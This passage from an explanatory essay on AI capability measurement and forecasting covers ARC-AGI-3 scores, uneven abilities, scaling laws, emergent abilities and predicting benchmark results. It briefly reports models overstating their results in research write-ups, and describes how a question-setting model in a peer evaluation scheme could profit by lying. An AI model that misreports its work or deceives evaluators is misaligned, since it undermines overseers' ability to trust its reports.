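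The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar ambiguity. Its makers confirmed that people could solve every task, but its web page listed an average human score of 60%. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it was unclear which tasks that average covered. A model scoring 80% could be above or below human level, depending on which figure was used.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Nine months later, the picture is completely different:

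| Results from | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

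The two columns differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, condensing it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

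The standard setup treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models with one another. The second column seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco remembered what they were thinking on the previous move. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

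Software written for particular games can help a model on one game without helping it on another. In the Foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% with software that researchers had built after studying three of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without that software. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score was the researchers' own. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is a more general aid, and it raised scores on private games.

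Training on similar games could also inflate the scores. The Foundation believes this happened with the benchmark's two earlier versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, though nobody had given it that information. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones by design, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

Strong results no longer require a large data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Notes like these can make up for a missing long-term memory,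 because they let the system learn each game without any change to the model itself.

The best systems can now learn unfamiliar puzzle games in about as few moves as the people who succeed at them, but they cost more. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The designers intended each game to take at most 20 minutes.

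The Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version starts with a large gap by design. The 0.5% in March therefore doesn't measure the overall gap between AI and people. The 100% in December doesn't show that this gap has closed, and the Foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas.

### Ahead and behind at the same time

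In mathematics, the best systems have helped solve problems that no person had solved. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

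Results in AI research are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

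OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that this kind of unevenness arises because reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics fits, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. A new training method is harder to judge, since each experiment costs money and gives a noisy result. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well, because writing code had the lower of the two success rates, even though code is usually easier to check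 than most kinds of work.

These results also use different humans for comparison, so we can't combine them into a single measure of distance from human level. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the system that helped prove it went beyond what any of them had done. Epoch AI's models had to match a method that people had already found to work, which is a much higher standard than matching a typical researcher's output in the same time. OpenAI gives a percentage for its result but no human success rate on the same tasks.

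Unevenness matters most in work that needs many abilities at once. Suppose a research project has six steps, each of which must succeed. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 53% of projects. If its success rate on one step is only 25%, it completes about 15%, and perfecting the other five steps would raise that only to 25%. Fixing the weak step would raise it from 15% to 53% at once. A system can therefore seem far from replacing a researcher and then come much closer after one improvement. (The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that no person steps in to help.)

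It also matters for ControlAI's cap on general intelligence. If the cap applied to a system's weakest ability, a system could be superhuman at hacking and biology and remain legal because it was bad at one unrelated thing. If it applied to the strongest ability, chess computers would have exceeded it in 1997. If it applied to an average, the result would depend on how the abilities were weighted. A regulator worried about a particular danger would do better to limit the abilities that danger requires.

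### Measuring beyond people

All the scales above stop being informative once systems are far enough ahead of humans. A system at the 99th percentile may be slightly or vastly better than nearly everyone. The world-population scale extends further, but with B at 10, a level 10 question is one that one person in 10 billion could answer, and only about 8 billion people are alive. METR's time horizon can't be measured with tasks that nobody has finished, because there is no human time to record.

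One solution is to use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two large prime factors of a number can be extremely difficult, but anybody with a computer can check them by multiplying. Somebody still has to choose the problems, though, and if every system fails on an open problem, the failure doesn't show whether the problem is just out of reach or impossible. Many important tasks, such as planning a business or persuading a crowd, also have no answer that a program can check.

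Another is to drop the answer key and compare systems with one another. Chess already works this way. Leaving draws aside, a player's Elo rating gives the odds of winning as

odds = 10^(rating difference / 400)

Suppose chess engine A is rated 400 points above the best human, and engine B is rated 400 points above engine A. Each gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so engine B's odds against the human are 100 to 1, even if they never play. This works only if the gaps add up, which testers can check among players who still sometimes beat one another. General reasoning has no single game that could be used the way chess is here.

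Models could instead set problems for one another, scoring when an opponent fails. But a model could win by asking unfair questions, such as "What number am I thinking of?" Requiring the setter to know the answer doesn't prevent this, because a model can multiply two very large primes and ask for the factors. A judge could reject unfair questions, but would need to be about as capable as the contestants.

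A larger group of models doesn't need a judge. One model writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. The others each give a probability, p, that the answer is yes, and lose (p − y)² points, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model that wrote the question earns more points the further apart the others' probabilities are. It earns a lot for a question that only the stronger models can answer, but nothing for asking whether a secret number is even if the others all sensibly say 50%.

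In this scheme, the setter can gain by lying. Suppose the question is whether 2 + 2 = 4 and the setter commits to "no". Three models that take the question at face value put 100% on "yes" and lose a point each, while two that allow for a lie put 50% and lose only a quarter of a point. The setter earns a reward for disagreement that an honest answer would not have produced. The ranking then partly measures how well models predict one another's behaviour, which may be a real part of intelligence but isn't the same as answering correctly. And if every model shares the same mistaken belief, they won't disagree, so the scheme won't reveal the error.

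People could also judge a debate between two models that argue for opposite answers. This lets a weaker judge assess stronger models if exposing a bad argument is easier than inventing a convincing one. But a judge who doesn't understand the subject may reward the more persuasive model, even if its answer is wrong.

Comparing current models with each other only ranks them, and the ranking stays the same if they all improve equally. To measure progress, testers have to keep old models in the comparison. To measure how far the newest model is above people, they also need a chain of contests linking it to models that people can still beat.

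## Predicting ability before training, from compute and smaller models

All the scales described so far need a finished model to test. Miotti's third and fourth premises concern the time before training, when developers know only how much compute and data they plan to use. Developers can already make one very accurate forecast then, of how well the model will predict text, but it doesn't cover what the model will be able to do.

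### Why error in predicting text follows a curve

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.80 means the model is about as uncertain as if six tokens were equally likely to come next, since ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

The simplest scaling law is

L(C) = c + aC^−b

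Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to small models. The constant c is the irreducible error, which no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose that c is 1.40, that the rest of the loss is 0.625 for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by a fifth. The loss is then 2.025 at 10^22 FLOP, 1.90 at 10^23 and 1.80 at 10^24.

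Loss is easier to extrapolate than a test score because training reduces it directly and because it is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so chance has little effect on it. It also reflects very small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls, even though it would still usually get the token wrong.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, predicted the loss at every point in training. They relied on loss curves having almost the same shape for small and large models once rescaled. Using models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), they predicted the whole curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. This was a short extrapolation, since that model needed only about three times the compute of the largest one they had fitted.

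Small models can also mislead. Loss depends on how developers divide their compute between a larger network and more text, so a fuller version of the law has a term for each:

L(N, D) = c + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted numbers. Of the two most influential studies on the best balance between them, one concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data, and the other found in 2022 that they should grow at the same rate. Because of the first study, developers trained several early language models on too little text.

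In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty of predicting from small models to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 combinations, a curve fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model.

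Even with good tuning, the fitted law can depend on which training runs are sampled. When Lourie and colleagues fitted it to different samples, the curves agreed closely near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible error. In the invented example, a curve with c = 1.20 instead of 1.40 can match the losses at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP exactly and differ by only about 0.004 in between. At 10^24 FLOP, it predicts a loss of 1.78 instead of 1.80.

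### From error to a test score

A difference of 0.02 in the loss sounds negligible, but developers need a second curve to convert the loss into a downstream score, the model's result on a task that people care about. Suppose that accuracy on some test is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(20(L − 1.80)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.18 | 0.05% |
| 10^22 | 2.03 | 1% |
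| 10^23 | 1.90 | 12% |
| 10^24 | 1.80 | 50% |
| 10^25 | 1.72 | 83% |

If the loss forecast for the model at 10^24 FLOP is off by 0.02 (about 1%) in either direction, the model's accuracy will be about 40% or 60% instead of 50%. The same error matters much less near the ends of the curve. At a loss of 1.60, for example, it would change the accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Long tasks, like the six-step research project in the previous section, magnify the error again. A model that is 95% reliable at each step of a ten-step task completes it 60% of the time, while one that is 90% reliable completes it 35% of the time. In this example, a 5-point error in predicting the reliability of each step becomes a 25-point error in predicting success on the whole task.

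The second curve is also harder to know in advance. Developers can fit it only to models that already score above chance, and the next model may not lie on the same curve.

### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made before it knew the results. The first was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the simple law above to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the loss shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

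The second forecast was of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^−k

with α and k fitted to the smaller models. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

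This result was impressive, but it was narrower than a forecast of how well GPT-4 would program. The formula works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because researchers can't estimate a pass rate for a problem that those models never pass. It therefore can't predict abilities that the small models lack, which are the ones that would worry a regulator most. It also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the usual score, which is the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem every time and another 25% of the time, its average pass rate is 62.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 50%.

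OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible when it was made, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Meta's forecast for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used both steps. Meta first trained models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren (unrelated to Chollet's ARC). It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, did slightly better than predicted.

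Meta's first step extrapolated by a factor of 3,800, but the second also drew on larger models. Meta fitted the S-shaped curve to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute, so it already knew how accuracy behaved at lower losses. The choice of test also made the prediction easier. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it a year earlier, and if the new model was going to score about as high, an error in the loss would hardly have changed the predicted score.

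Meta also used scaling laws to plan the model. It calculated that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens would be best for its compute budget, and settled on 405 billion parameters. Developers can rely on the laws more safely for choosing a model's size, because Meta found that a slightly wrong size changes the loss little.

### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. On tasks that required these abilities, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved quickly. The examples included multi-step reasoning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that Wei and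 colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of each correct token, the same models improved smoothly.

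The ten-step task works the same way:

| Reliability at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a tester gave the first model 100 such tasks, it would probably fail them all, and the tester might conclude that it completely lacked the ability. Marking each step would show that the model already got about half the steps right.

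The main counterexamples are tasks where performance still jumps under a different metric. The survey cites a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference translation. However, BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, and a model must get all four words right to match a four-word sequence. BLEU therefore also makes steady progress look more sudden than it is, though less than exact matching does.

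Even with smooth measures, scores on multiple-choice tests remained hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that the difficulty comes from the probability that models give to the wrong options. For example, a small model might give 20% to the right answer and 10% to the most likely wrong one, with the rest spread over other text, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The probability of the right answer has risen as predicted, but the model now chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options for each question.

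Schaeffer and colleagues can still claim that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model. Wei and colleagues' practical point also stands, since a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate when smaller models all score zero, and the finer measure that would have given a warning may not exist until someone knows to look for it. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters to a regulator, because someone who gets only nine of the ten steps in making a weapon right doesn't have a working weapon. The sensible approach is to forecast each step and then calculate the chance of completing them all, but that requires knowing what the steps are.

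### How often the curves hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of models on 46 tasks and found that on only 18 (39%) did performance follow a simple curve when plotted against loss. As models grew, performance on the other 28 worsened, improved and then declined, varied noisily, showed no trend, or improved abruptly.

Small choices also changed the results. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that switching this text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a test of conversational question answering. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On one, a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, partly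 because the studies gave models different numbers of answers to choose from.

The 39% comes from a single set of models and depends on classing S-shaped score curves as irregular, though other researchers fit such curves routinely. It is therefore not a success rate for forecasts in general. Some tasks may also have looked irregular only because the models were too similar. In one of the two studies, a reading test showed no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

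Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion by skipping the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy, Q, directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q), accuracy (Q) might rise from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first adjusted so that random guessing would score zero.

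Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curve to the smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case. The direct formula had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for versions of the two-step method. They blame the difference on errors in the first step that grow in the second.

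They also tried a more flexible curve with a bend in it, which fitted the smaller models better than the simple formula but predicted the larger ones slightly worse (average error 2.7% against 2.0%). A close fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

These results conflict less with Lourie, Hu and Cho's than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method, the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, and fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that the fits are unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed a curve, but scores on maths and code stayed at chance. More compute did not make up for the missing data at the sizes they tested.

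Forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark by leaving the larger models out of the fit. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When it included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, well beyond that range, so the limit evidently isn't universal.

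The relationship between compute and ability can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of compute. The estimates were mostly stable, except in maths, where they kept rising. A forecast of maths scores based on older estimates would therefore have been too low.

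### Better signals from small models

A small model's score on a reasoning test may be almost useless for predicting how a larger model will perform, because small models score close to zero whether their training data is good or bad. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) argues that researchers should instead measure how well small models predict text, which is closer to how they were trained. Models that can't solve a maths problem may still differ in how much probability they assign to a correct solution.

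Forecast error can depend heavily on which measurement is used. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early snapshots of a model to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. On ARC Challenge, the error was 2 points with the best substitute measure, 7 with a curve based on compute, and 13 with a curve based on general loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The method also worked on model families that were not in the network's training data. This supports the view in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* that good predictions don't require a theory of intelligence.

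Both methods use snapshots of a model already in training. A developer could use them to decide whether to stop a run early, but they can't replace a forecast made before the run starts.

Another option is to give the small model extra training on the task, in case practice is all it lacks. In Meta's tests of Llama 3, training on practice problems from GSM8K raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the test by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which already did well without them. A small model with practice may therefore give an early indication of what a large one can do without it. But to make a forecast, a developer would need to know how much practice corresponds to how much extra size, and that may differ from task to task.

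### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the reasoning ability of current models comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This can make a model much better at maths without any change in its pretraining compute.

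Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve for this stage:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and B is 1, the pass rate is 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

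Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They used three separate runs to estimate a margin of about 2 points either way on the ceiling. They measured success on 1,000 maths problems held back from the training set, so the forecast was about more problems of the same kind.

The ceiling depends on details of the method. In one comparison, calculating the last layer of the network with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better at first had lower ceilings. A regulator who knew only a company's planned compute could not have predicted either result.

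Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curves on other kinds of problem. They trained a model from the Qwen family on maths, fitted curves to its first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average score, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

They compared Khatri and colleagues' curve with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. Later, the model trained only on maths kept improving at a steady rate, as the simpler formula predicted, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. It was not possible to tell from the early data which model would level off.

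The effects on other abilities varied even more. When Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma model the same maths training as Qwen, one model improved while the other got worse on many tasks outside maths.

A model's occasional successes before training may help predict what it will do afterwards. Before the maths training, Qwen solved 3.8% of the problems in a planning task on a single attempt, but 34% when it had 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it solved 9.9% on a single attempt. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, developers could look for dangerous abilities by sampling many answers beforehand. This might not find them all. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. But 16 attempts are too few to prove that a strategy is new, since one that the original model used 5% of the time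 would be missing from 44% of such samples.

Forecasters need to consider pretraining and reinforcement learning together, because how a model learns in the second stage depends on how well it was pretrained. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute in both stages and fitted a law for how pretraining changes the reinforcement learning curve. This law is closer to what a developer needs before training begins, but it covers only one way of training.

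### Laws or summaries

The evidence supports the claim that loss is close to a function of compute when the data and method are fixed. It does not support the stronger claim in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript from June 2026, that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." Krajewski and colleagues' models trained on C4 are a counterexample, since they used plenty of compute and still could not program.

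A smooth curve may also describe a benchmark more than a model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses what happens when a model makes repeated attempts at the same questions. If its chance of solving a question on each attempt is p, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But suppose that a benchmark contains questions of every difficulty, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is then

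1 / (k + 1)

which is close to a power law, the same kind of curve as a scaling law. The model fails on 10% of the questions after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If the benchmark's makers removed every question with p below 50%, the average would fall roughly exponentially instead. The model would be the same, but the "law" would have gone.

Scaling laws for loss deserve to be called laws more than the curves for reinforcement learning do, because researchers have found the same form with many kinds of model and data. Even so, researchers have to refit the numbers in the formula whenever the method changes. For reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues derived both of their formulas from a simplified account of how models learn to choose strategies, but only as approximations over a limited range. That is weak support, because a simple formula can approximate almost any smooth curve over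 a short enough range.

Bu and colleagues used results from convex optimisation, the mathematics of problems shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region. Based on this theory, they ignored an early part of training, where models don't yet behave this way. Their average error was 0.16%, compared with 0.71% to 1.06% for earlier methods. They also used the theory to work out how to adjust the learning rate for longer training runs, so that small and large models remain comparable. Lourie, Hu and Cho want a theory that explains exactly when scaling is unpredictable, which developers now find out by training the larger model.

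None of this requires a measure of intelligence, although loss can nearly serve as one within a single company. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. That would provide the law that premise 3 requires, with loss as the scale. But the relationship no longer holds when the training data changes, as it usually does from one generation of models to the next. It also doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached yet. Premise 4 depends on that information, and for now developers can get it only for tasks that they already know how to test and that smaller models can partly do.

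## Predicting the next model from the record of earlier ones

Developers can fit scaling laws by training small models. Outsiders can't, and companies often don't publish how much compute they used, but anyone can look up how earlier models scored. These scores allow some fairly accurate predictions, mostly about tests similar to those the earlier models took.

### From easy benchmarks to harder tasks

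One developer may get much more out of the same compute than another, so a single curve relating compute to scores fits models from different developers badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by using the scores of 77 open models on common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. These came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. Principal component analysis, the method that revealed "Claudiness", reduced the scores to a few numbers per model. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%.

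Within each family, the first component rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues used three components, but the method is easier to follow with one:

S = ν + θ log₁₀ C

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βS

S is the component, C is training compute, and p is the score on a harder task. Each family has its own ν and θ, but all families share α and β, so data from every model help to fit the second equation.

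Suppose family X reaches an S of 3 with 10^23 FLOP and gains 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, while family Y's S is always 1 lower at the same compute. If the right-hand side of the second equation is 2(S − 4), a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should score 50% if it belongs to X (S = 4) and 12% if it belongs to Y (S = 3).

Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of the other 30. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, they used even weaker models where necessary to keep the test from being too easy. The components predicted the improvement much better than compute did, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. With dozens of models on the chart instead of a handful, the sudden jumps looked like steep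 but smooth curves. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

They also used the results of much weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores as an agent, on tasks that take many steps. The predictions were accurate, but the test was very small, since they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions also relied on GPT-4's known scores on easier benchmarks, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Forecasting a model's scores before training it would require the first equation, which a developer can fit only after training other models in the same family.

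Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this problem by using release date instead of compute. They predicted the first component from the date, then the score from the component. In tests on past data from 38 models, their forecasts for the leading models had a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 11.9 for forecasts directly from compute. The release date reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute, though it doesn't itself make a model better. The data included few leading models, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

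In a larger test, compute improved predictions only modestly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used compute to fit curves meant to lie above 98% of models' scores, then checked them on models released in the following months. The share of scores below the curves missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for an estimate that ignored compute. The check covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

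### Filling in a scorecard

Once a new model has taken a few tests, forecasters can estimate its scores on others. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Old model 2 | 80% | 50% | 31% |
| New model | 90% | ? | ? |

Old model 2's odds of a correct answer are four times old model 1's on every test. On test A, the new model's odds are 9 to 1, which is nine times old model 1's. If the same factor applies to the other tests, the new model should score 69% on B (odds of 9 to 4) and 50% on C (1 to 1).

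Suppose the new model then takes test B and scores 80%. Its odds there are 16 times old model 1's. The geometric mean of the two factors is 12, which raises the forecast for C to 57%. If B and C are both programming tests and A is not, B is probably the better guide, and using its factor of 16 alone raises the forecast to 64%.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built BenchPress, a program that predicts models' missing benchmark scores from published ones. It estimates a general level for each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction based on two factors, because some models are relatively better at some kinds of test. It used 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. With half of each model's scores hidden, the program's median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 points.

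They also tried to predict the scores of 27 new releases using only models that had come out earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are zero by definition, and only about a quarter of the real predictions are at least as accurate as the reported median.

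The program was more accurate when similar models were on record, when many models had taken the benchmark, and when scores on another benchmark closely tracked its scores. The program could also estimate how reliable each prediction was, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. That helps a developer decide which expensive tests to skip, though a regulator would care most about cases in which a model does something its other scores don't suggest.

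### Asking a language model

Another method is to describe a test to a language model and ask it to predict the score. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers and described each experiment without naming the benchmark or giving any scores. For papers published in 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended, its predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average every time.

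Seven PhD students also made 140 of these predictions and were off by 19.6 points, hardly better than the 21.7 they would have got by always guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions. An error of 15 points is too large for most purposes, but GPT-5 was much better than chance at telling which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder.

Language models predict test scores better when they know which system took the test. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave three leading models a system's name, some public facts and a few sample questions, and asked what share of the questions the system would get right. The models ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for always ranking the newer system first. Without seeing any of a system's answers, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated its score about as accurately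 as an estimate based on four to eight marked answers.

Most of this seems to be knowledge of the systems' reputations. Claude did almost as well when it saw only the name and the sample questions. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, with no sample questions, its rankings were only 2 points better than ranking by release date, a difference that could be due to chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar with GPT-5.5. Given the scores of five similar models, it predicted missing scores with a median error of 3.5 points when it saw the real names and 4.7 when it didn't, about the same as BenchPress.

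### Outside the range of the record

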